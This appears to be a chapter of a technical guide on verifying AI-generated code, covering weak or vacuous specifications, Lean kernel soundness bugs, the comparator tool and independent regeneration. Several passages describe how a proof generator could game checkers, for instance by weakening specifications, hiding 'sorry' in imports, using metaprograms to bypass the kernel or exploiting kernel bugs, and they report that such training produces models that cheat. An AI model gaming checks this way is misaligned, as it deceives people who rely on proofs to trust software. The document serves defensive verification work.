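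Even very technical software may lack a precise specification. Python has a manual but no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does (Andrews and Zhang, 2026, *Formalizing CPython*). Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test the copies against the original and prove statements about them. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Formalising software can evidently be useful without an agreed specification. But a copy of CPython also reproduces its quirks, and someone has to decide which of them are bugs.

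*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also distinguishes finding bugs from establishing correctness. When one model writes both the formal description and the proofs, the process can find real bugs very effectively, but it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

Live services are even harder to specify, because their users come to depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem with the service through which customers reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but a complete definition of "correct" was hard to write. A month after publishing its 239 proofs, Anthropic described checking the new service against the old one instead of proving it correct.

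These objections to proof don't apply where the requirement is precise and the code has few connections to anything else. The benefit calculation is a good candidate because the rule is already in writing and a proof can cover every household. If the town raises the basic limit from 1,200 to 1,300, someone changes one number in the theorem and the generator has to produce a new program and proof. The code that fetches incomes from the tax office is a worse candidate because a proof about it would have to assume how the server behaves, including when it fails, and couldn't guarantee that the server behaves that way.

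## Checking that the specification says what was wanted

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, a proof checker can correctly accept a proof about a program that does the wrong thing.

### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

Suppose the official's first attempt at a specification for the benefit program is "whoever qualifies has an income at or below the limit". This restricts only approvals, so the program with "less than" and one that refuses everyone both satisfy it. The table compares this attempt with five others:

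| Specification | Correct program | "Less than" | Refuses everyone | Approves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever qualifies has an income at or below the limit | meets it | meets it | meets it | fails |
| Whoever has an income at or below the limit qualifies | meets it | fails | fails | meets it |
| Both statements | meets it | fails | fails | fails |
| Both, but only for incomes that differ from the limit | meets it | meets it | fails | fails |
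| Both, but with "below" instead of "at or below" | fails | meets it | fails | fails |
| Both, but only for households with at least one member and fewer than one | meets it | meets it | meets it | meets it |

Only "both statements" accepts the correct program and rejects the other three.

A specification is *sound* if it allows every correct output, and *complete* if it excludes every wrong one. Let W(x, y) mean that y is a correct output for input x, and S(x, y) that the specification allows it. Then for every input x that the program should handle and every output y:

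- soundness: if W(x, y), then S(x, y)
- completeness: if S(x, y), then W(x, y)

The official's first attempt is sound but incomplete, because it allows the program to refuse a family of three at 2,000. The version with "below" is neither sound nor complete, because it forbids approving that family and allows refusing it. Every program satisfies the last version, because its precondition requires a household to have at least one member and fewer than one, which is impossible. A specification so weak that wrong programs satisfy it is called *vacuous*, and this one is the extreme case.

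People often discover an unsound specification when they fail to prove that a correct program meets it and look into why. But if the same generator wrote the program and the specification, both may contain the same mistake, in which case the proof will succeed.

Authors use these words differently. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) uses "soundness failures" for formal statements that are provably wrong or trivially true, so the term covers both kinds of fault. "Sound" has another meaning for proof checkers, where it means that the checker accepts only valid proofs.

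### What "verified" can leave out

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single verification rate hides three separate questions: whether the verifier accepted the proof, whether the proved statement refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement.

A verifier can accept a program that should return the largest number in a list without checking that it does. In one version of such a program, the specification file defines "largest" correctly, but the program has no postcondition, so the proof never uses the definition. In another version, the postcondition uses the definition, but the definition accepts any number that is at least zero. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it.

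Vempaty and colleagues wrote a quick check for missing links in Dafny programs. A program passes if it has at least one postcondition that names a function or predicate (a true-or-false condition) defined in the separate specification file. They applied the check to a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python. They reran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval and two other sets of programming problems, with ten attempts per problem:

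| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs that passed the link check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example has no postcondition and lists the expected results as test statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. For most programs, the verifier had therefore proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about the program's answers. Most of the HumanEval programs did work, and 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs added little to the evidence from the tests.

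Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing link doesn't prove that a specification is empty. A program that should double a number x can have the postcondition "the result equals 2x". This is exactly right, but it fails the check because it names nothing from the specification file, while a definition that is true of every output passes. The 1.9% therefore partly reflects a convention that Li and colleagues did not set out to follow. The 5.3% is more informative, because a program without a postcondition has no proof about its results.

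Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, which produces Rust programs and rejects any component that fails the link check. On 208 small problems, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified and linked programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On 687 harder problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. A weak specification is one possible cause, but the translation into Rust or the tests themselves could also be at fault, and the totals don't show which was most common.

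The 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests on the harder set then went through a stricter evaluation, which compared each precondition with a reference and ran each postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. Since all 1,316 already had accepted proofs and had passed the tests, most of the failures presumably came from the specifications. A working program can have a specification that would also accept a wrong program, so passing tests is weak evidence that the specification is right.

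### Six checks on a specification

Someone who has a formal specification and the original requirement can check one against the other in this order:

1. Fix the specification before the code exists.
2. Run it on outputs known to be right or wrong.
3. Find out whether altered programs satisfy it.
4. Look for contradictory or overly narrow preconditions.
5. Translate it back into plain language.
6. Have a person who knows the requirement read it.

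Fixing the specification before writing the code prevents a model whose proof fails from weakening the specification instead of correcting the program. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a benchmark of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model writes a specification, then has to write and repair its code against that specification without changing it. A separate procedure scores whether the specification covers the requirement, so proving the code against an empty specification does not help.

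The second step doesn't need a program. The tester writes down some inputs with right and wrong answers, and the specification should allow the right answers and exclude the wrong ones. For a family of three at 2,000, "qualifies" is right and "refused" is wrong. The official's first attempt allows both, so it is too weak. As with tests of a program, the most useful cases are at the boundaries.

Trying to prove that deliberately altered programs meet the specification tests it more broadly, because a proof covers every permitted input. This is mutation testing applied to the specification. If the proof succeeds, either the alteration makes no difference or the specification is too weak. Programs that ignore their input, such as one that refuses everyone, are a sensible place to start. A failed proof attempt is less informative, since the prover may have run out of time, but finding one household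 for which the altered program breaks the specification shows that the specification rules that program out.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give the example of a function that must sort the numbers at every third position of a list and leave the others alone. Their specification has three conditions: the output contains the same numbers as the input, the other positions keep their values, and the values at every third position are in ascending order. Without the first condition, a program could write zero in every third position and still satisfy the specification.

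To rule out contradictory preconditions, it is enough to find one input that satisfies all of them, such as a single person with no income. But this doesn't show that the preconditions cover everyone they should. The table's fourth specification leaves out households exactly at the limit, and the faulty program then has a valid proof. Qian and colleagues catch this by checking the logical direction. Every input that satisfies the intended precondition must also satisfy the generated one. For postconditions the direction is reversed: the generated postcondition must imply the intended one. In symbols, with P for preconditions and Q for postconditions:

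- P(intended) ⇒ P(generated)
- Q(generated) ⇒ Q(intended)

The family of three at 2,000 satisfies the intended precondition but not the one that excludes incomes at the limit, so that specification fails.

Postconditions can also conflict, so that no program satisfies them all. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents build verified software, lets agents submit machine-checked proofs that the benchmark is wrong. An agent can prove that the reference program violates its specification, that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications can be satisfied separately but not together. The checkout function in Shashank's study had the last problem, because its rules on shipping and totals conflicted. Without a way to report such conflicts, the benchmark would count them as the agent's failures.

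For the fifth step, someone who hasn't seen the requirement should translate the formal specification into ordinary language, because a translator who knows the rule may write down what the formula ought to mean rather than what it does mean. The official's first attempt would be translated as "no household above the limit qualifies", and a reader would notice that this leaves out who must be approved.

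Translating a specification into plain language can still hide technical errors. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose the specification has the program approve a household exactly when "limit − income" is at least 0, and both are natural numbers. The condition is true for every income, so the specification requires the program to approve everyone. A translator could easily translate this condition as "income must not exceed the limit". Running the specification on a family of three with an income of 2,500, which is above the limit, would expose the mistake.

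A person has to decide whether the specification matches what was wanted. As AI produces more proofs, trust increasingly rests on specifications and assumptions, and Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that these are what people most need to audit. Examples can help reviewers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest that AI systems could find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. For example, if the income limit for a household of three is 2,000, a caseworker who can't read Lean can still say whether a household with an income of exactly 2,000 should qualify. The answer determines whether the rule should require an income "below" the limit or "at or below" it.

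### How well models write specifications

Yang and colleagues tested six models on the 164 HumanEval problems. For each problem, a model received a description and a correct program and had to write a specification for the proof assistant Rocq. The problems had an average of 756 correct outputs and ten wrong ones each, and the researchers produced the wrong ones by altering the correct program. A specification passed if it compiled and a language model proved that it allowed every correct output but found no proof that it allowed any wrong one.

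Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28% of its specifications passing, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1.2%. Most of the failures are probably due to the difficulty of the proofs rather than errors in the specifications. When the researchers ran part of the same test on their own carefully reviewed specifications, the best prover could show that all correct outputs were allowed for only 50 of the 164 (30.5%). A model's score of 28% is therefore close to what expert specifications could have achieved. The test can also be too lenient. If the language model wrongly judges that a specification excludes a bad output, no one attempts to prove that the specification allows it.

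Fortunately, some specifications don't need a proof for each example. For the benefit rule, a computer can just put the numbers into the inequality.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a more technical task, supplying missing annotations for 303 functions. VeriFast checks C programs that manage memory directly, and it needs many annotations, such as loop invariants and descriptions of which memory a function may use. The models' pre- and postconditions preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of cases, but VeriFast verified only 31.4% of the functions. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors examined came from weak knowledge of this kind of verifier, including its syntax.

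The 92% can't be compared with Yang's 28%, because Fan and colleagues described the intended behaviour to the models in three ways, including in VeriFast's own language, and keeping a given condition intact is easier than writing one. The other 8% still matter, as do the 9% of cases in which a model changed what the C code did. A model asked only to help with a proof may change what it was supposed to prove, so the reviewer should compare the specification and the code with the originals afterwards.

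Qian and colleagues found that self-written specifications were a major bottleneck on their benchmark too, and that a more sophisticated specification doesn't necessarily make verification more likely to succeed. This is expected, since a stricter specification gives the prover more to establish. A pipeline that rewards only accepted proofs therefore encourages weak specifications.

### Errors in published benchmarks

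People make mistakes in formal statements too, and expert review doesn't catch them all. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used sets of mathematical problems in Lean for testing AI provers. The audit covered 10,318 problems, counting different versions of the same sets. Automatic checkers reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with machine-checkable evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict one another.

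The 398 findings may cover fewer than 398 different problems, because the same fault can appear in several versions of a set. Of the 398, 208 came from a single set, ProverBench, where 199 findings concerned the use of axioms. Lean takes axioms as true without proof, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing an axiom that states the answer. Most of the other 4,435 findings were warnings, for example about a division whose divisor might be zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so such an expression compiles but may not mean what its author intended.

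One problem about repeating sequences shows how a vacuous statement can arise. To make N the smallest period, the statement required that no smaller number be a period. But under the formal definition, some smaller number always counted as a period. No sequence could meet the conditions, so any conclusion followed from them, and a prover could complete the proof without doing the mathematics.

Defects in problem statements can raise or lower an AI prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems whose statements had been proved defective. After researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and on another set of problems, the provers' scores fell after people repaired the statements.

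A surprisingly easy proof is a useful warning that the specification may be wrong. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the statement Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

The audit also tested whether language models can find mismatches between a formal statement and the original problem. On 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. The problems came from reports of known errors, so the share of correct alarms would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection with fewer errors. A model can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but someone still has to examine each alarm.

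### Requirements about the physical world

Some requirements concern what happens after the program gives its answer. For example, the town might want no family to lose its home because of a wrong refusal. A specification that describes only household size, income and the program's decision cannot express this requirement. It would also have to describe rents, savings and other sources of help.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework for such cases, called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

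- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model

Whether the guarantee is a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, it depends on the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong at any given step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

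Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may work until a system starts optimising it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the town measured hardship by the number of appeals, a system could lower that number by making it harder to appeal.

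The writer of a specification can choose which errors to accept. A DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That specification is precise, but it allows any dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. A more cautious specification could permit only sequences that experts know to be harmless. It would exclude more dangerous sequences, but it would also forbid many useful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cautious conditions of this kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. They also suggest using several specifications, or defining safety for a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, it may be easier to write a rule against collisions for a car than to define "pedestrian" for its camera software.

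Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and the physical world is known only approximately. For example, engineers verified properties of the software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

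Dickson thinks the biological examples are even harder. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from, and he expects AI to solve these problems too late to help. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that a particular machine was built that way, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

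Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. A commenter adds that checking for particular pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. These are fair replies to part of Dickson's argument, but the 2024 paper also describes a more ambitious system that would judge whether any sequence could be used to harm human health. Dickson's objection applies to that system, which would need a far more demanding model of biology.

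Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a model good enough for planning an attack may still be too opaque for people to check, or too inaccurate to rule out every other way of causing harm.

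Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Another commenter agreed that this could work for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. Specifying that a program won't harm anything else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, and the specification would have to describe that bug to rule this out. Better provers don't remove this difficulty, because the specification has to be written before anything can be proved.

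The same disagreement came up when a co-author of the paper defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The post proposes the approach for AI systems that might be able to manipulate their users, and one critic of the post asked how anyone could write a specification that rules out exploiting human psychology. There is more agreement about software. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks the biological proposals are far beyond current science, broadly supports using AI to build formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

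The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has funded these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The programme first focused on systems that control physical equipment. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it would build more general verification tools, and named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. Ammann, who now directs the programme, confirmed in May 2026 that its first focus is cybersecurity. The stated reasons are faster AI progress than expected and a lower chance of timely international agreement. The programme still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices later. Ammann also lists as unsolved a problem that Dickson raised, which is how to give someone who receives a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system they are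 using.

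## Checking the proof checker and the assumptions behind a proof

Even with the right specification, the town can't always rely on a proof. The checker may have a bug and accept an invalid proof, or a valid proof may depend on an assumption that is false when the program runs. Both problems occurred with Lean in 2026.

### What a proof takes for granted

Suppose the town has a Lean proof that its benefit program approves a household exactly when the income is at or below the limit. Before relying on the program, the town has to trust:

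- the logic, whose rules must not allow anyone to prove a contradiction
- the kernel, which must apply those rules correctly
- any added axioms
- the compiler, which turns the program into machine code, and the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and files while the program runs
- the processor and the operating system, which must behave as the compiler expects
- the unproved parts of the program, such as the code that fetches incomes from the tax office

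A flaw in the logic, the kernel or an axiom can make a false theorem look proved. Flaws in the compiler, the machine or the unproved code don't make the theorem false, but they can still make the running program go wrong. Proofs about compiled code, like those for the 123 libraries, don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do rely on formal models of the processor and of Linux.

A checker that accepts a single contradiction is useless, because it can then be used to prove any statement. Suppose it accepts both P and not-P. From P, it follows that "P or Q" is true for any statement Q, such as "the program with 'less than' is correct". Since not-P rules out P, Q must be true. People who find such a flaw, called a soundness bug, therefore usually demonstrate it by proving False, a statement that should have no proof.

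### Lean's escalating checks

Suppose the generator returns the program with "less than", together with a file that supposedly proves it correct. The Lean Language Reference describes four checks that the town could apply, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it rules out | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | Missing steps in this theorem, honest bugs in proof-writing tools | Imported files, added axioms, the kernel |
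| List of axioms | Missing proofs and added axioms in anything the theorem uses | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported files, the kernel |
| lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel, some bugs in how Lean keeps track of proofs | The format of the stored files, the meaning of the statement, the kernel |
| comparator | A changed statement, harmful code in the proof file | The town's own statement, the sandbox, comparator itself, the kernel |

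The ticks mean that the kernel accepted a proof based on the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. They appear even if the proof of one of those earlier theorems is unfinished. The generator could write the false claim "x is below the limit exactly when x is at or below it" in an imported file, use `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) in place of its proof, and then use the claim to complete the main theorem.

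The command `#print axioms benefit_correct` exposes this trick, because Lean treats a missing proof as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, are a standard part of Lean's logic. The town should reject a proof that uses any others.

Neither check is safe against a hostile file, because Lean runs code from the file while processing it. A file can define new notation and commands, and the programs behind them (metaprograms) can do almost anything on the computer, including adding a theorem without passing it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by running every proof in the stored build results through the kernel. But it relies on the stored files having a valid format, and it doesn't help if a metaprogram has changed what "≤" means in the theorem or has tampered with Lean itself.

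For comparator, the town writes the theorem in its own file, called the challenge. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes what the tool then does:

1. It builds the challenge and the generator's file in a sandbox.
2. It exports the contents of both as plain data.
3. It confirms that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
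5. It sends the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, also through nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust.

The town must not build the generator's file beforehand, because code in the file could alter the challenge. The sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware, so the trusted base includes them too.

The benefit theorem refers to the program, so the program has to be in the challenge too. It is safest for a person to read the generated program and copy it there, so that the generator supplies only the proof. Comparator can also let the generator fill in a definition, but it then checks little more than the definition's name, type and axioms. According to Reservoir, someone must inspect the definition as well. For example, a generator asked to state whether a conjecture is true could define its answer as the conjecture itself and then trivially prove the two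 equivalent.

According to the manual, comparator is necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large prizes. This seems inconsistent with its rule that unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as malicious. Once someone has set comparator up, running it on another proof takes little effort, so anyone who relies on AI-written proofs may as well use it.

### False proofs that passed in 2026

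In March 2026, people working with Claude found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, the proof assistant used for the proofs about the 123 libraries. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions such bugs, called soundness bugs, in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted, and the bug did not affect comparator.

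Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's file had no missing proofs and no added axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of False.

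In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura's explanation of how one false proof passed two checkers, Lean's kernel and nanoda. The kernel's flaw concerned nested inductive types, which are definitions in which a new kind of data appears inside another kind, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. In some of these definitions, the kernel dropped a part without checking it. Nanoda checked that part but had an unrelated flaw. When a proof took a component out of a structure, nanoda did not confirm that the structure was of the right type. The false proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel dropped.

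A second checker protects much better against accidents than against someone trying to get past it. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000 invalid proofs, and their bugs are unrelated. About one invalid proof in 100 million would then pass both by accident. But someone trying to fool them needs only one usable bug in each, and can sometimes exploit both bugs in the same proof. If each checker has a 30% chance of containing such a bug, there is a 9% chance that both do. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large with any realistic values.

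Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* says that the bug could be used even against comparator and urges users to update nanoda too. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before the report about Lean. The false proof passed a version of nanoda only a week old, so users who want the protection of a second checker have to keep both checkers up to date.

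Kumar thinks the two bugs came to light so close together by coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests instead that models strong enough to find the bug had just become available.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five definite soundness bugs: the two from July and three later ones. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without a second kernel.

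*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on 9 September, reports a different kind of flaw. Lean's kernel can evaluate an expression by working through its logical definition. If a proof uses this option, Lean can instead run compiled code and trust the result, which is often much faster. A generator might, for instance, use compiled code to prove something about all 30,006 combinations of household size and income. Trail of Bits, working with GPT-5.6, found a function for extracting part of a text that gave an empty result by its logical definition but returned some text when compiled. The company used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a proof that got its blue ticks.

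The kernel had worked correctly. Any use of compiled code adds an axiom, so the trick shows up in the list of axioms, and comparator can't check such proofs. The manual calls the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`, but it has another name in Trail of Bits' listing, so accepting only the three standard axioms is safer than searching for a forbidden one. The flawed function could also corrupt memory. Lean's developers merged a fix for that about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

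The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* then announced repairs for three more routes to a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models:

| Flaw | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| The kernel skipped a safeguard when it couldn't tell whether something was a proof or data | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
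| The runtime's count of references to an object could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

The second of these flaws complicates the usual advice to choose an independent checker, because how a checker came to be written is only a rough guide to which bugs it shares with another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean itself, as not really independent because it derives directly from the official kernel. Lean4lean did share the Collatz bug, but it seems to have avoided the flaw that nanoda, a separately written program, let through.

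### Faults outside the proved code

A program can have a valid proof and still crash because of something the proof doesn't cover. One example is lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. In April 2026 a researcher had a Claude agent attack it, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up early.

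Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, on compression, decompression and the reading of archive files. It also used tools that detect invalid memory access, and wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in the original zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. It had found two other bugs:

- The Lean runtime could write past the end of its memory. When a program asked for an extremely large block, the calculation of its size wrapped round to a small number, and the runtime reserved far too little space. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug.
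- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files could crash. It believed the size stated in a file's header and tried to reserve that much memory, while the standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the real one.

No theorem covered the archive reader. The runtime bug is more worrying because other Lean programs rely on the same runtime, however good their proofs are. If the town ran a verified benefit program written in Lean, that program would depend on it too.

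The proofs probably explain only part of the clean result. The main theorem doesn't apply to the damaged files that fuzzers mostly supply, because the compressor never produced them. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary code anyway, as Rust does, and Claude credited the language in its own assessment. The theorem does rule out returning the wrong data when decompressing data that lean-zip itself compressed, but fuzzing for crashes wouldn't detect that kind of error.

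Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in software that people had verified. They studied three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 |
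| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors, so finding none is impressive. Even mature unverified systems of this kind have many such errors.

Most of the 16 bugs came from false assumptions about what surrounds the verified code, such as the operating system or the network. Verdi's server relied on the operating system to deliver each client request in one piece, and crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A user could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Two bugs in IronFleet's verification tools were worse in principle, because they could make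 the tools accept an incorrect program.

The systems were research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. In the code they examined, the bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines where proved and unproved parts meet. That is little enough code to test thoroughly, and a toolkit they built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

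In the town's system, that target is the code that fetches incomes and passes them to the proved calculation. If this code passes weekly amounts instead of monthly ones, the theorem about monthly incomes remains true, but families over the limit get the benefit.

### How far small kernels and quick repairs help

Defenders of proof assistants can argue that false proofs are a small risk because kernels are short enough to audit, several independent ones exist, and developers repair bugs within hours. This argument is convincing for honest proofs. The Collatz bug could be reached only through a metaprogram, and the three from September required deliberately constructed input, so someone writing an ordinary proof would be unlikely to trigger them.

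It is less convincing for a generator that keeps trying until something passes. Lean's release notes from July to September describe eight soundness bugs, three of which were found within five weeks of the August repairs, so there are probably more. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that de Moura responded to the Collatz bug by saying, "This is going to keep happening."

The kernel also depends on other code. One of the September bugs was in the runtime it runs on. The same release requires a recent version of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results.

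Using more checkers helps. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, had 36 entries in late November 2026, some of them variants of the same program. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs. The current official kernel and nanoda reject all 97, while nine of the entries accept at least one. A perfect score shows that a checker avoids the mistakes covered by the test set, which may not cover mistakes found later. Extra checks take little computing time. Rechecking Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, takes the official kernel about 34 minutes, nanoda 16 minutes and the fastest entry about one minute.

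Another approach is to prove the checker itself correct. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a checker that has been proved correct, but for a different logic from Lean's. Lean4lean works towards the same goal for Lean, and its partial proof has already exposed one soundness bug.

Quick repairs help only after someone has reported the bug. The people who found the bugs of 2026 made them public, but if a generator came across one in training, the kernel would accept its false proofs. Repairing a kernel also does not correct its past approvals. Brossard points out that an organisation that had used Lean proofs as evidence for a security certificate would have to check them again with the repaired kernel. The town should keep its proof files and recheck them after every kernel repair.

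Two people who work in formal methods have publicly bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool human experts. One predicts that, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently important result that passes comparator but is wrong, and that experienced Lean programmers who examine it will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement. He argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs, because a computer can score them automatically, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat.

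His opponent, who reviews metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice quickly. Comparator exports a suspicious proof as plain data, which they can inspect in many ways without running any of the generator's code. A trick that gets past the kernel also tends to fail elsewhere. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when written as ordinary Lean code. He worries more about a small trick buried in an enormous proof, now that models can write 100 million lines.

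The Collatz case doesn't settle the matter. Three days passed between publication and the bug report, but even the bettor who expects trouble accepts that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see it was a cheat. The reviewers also had good reason to be suspicious, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention at once. No expert will spend two days on a proof about a town's benefit program, but that proof needs only a few ordinary lines, so the town can refuse any version that defines its own notation or commands.

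## Regenerating the artifact independently and comparing the results

Most generated programs will never have a proof of correctness, and often there is no older program to compare them with. Testers can instead use *independent regeneration*, which means producing more versions from the same requirement by another route, running them all on the same inputs and looking for disagreements. If the requirement allows only one correct output for each input, any disagreement shows that at least one version is wrong.

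### How to compare versions

1. Fix the requirement in its original wording. Specify the form of the output too, including any rounding, because correct programs can differ in the last decimal place if they add numbers in a different order.
2. Obtain two or more further versions from other AI models or from a programmer, perhaps in other programming languages. Give each author only the requirement, not the artifact or its tests.
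3. Run a few basic tests and discard any version that fails them.
4. Run the remaining versions on the same inputs, including boundary cases and many random ones.
5. Settle each disagreement by reading the requirement.
6. Correct the faulty versions and run everything again, since one error can hide another.

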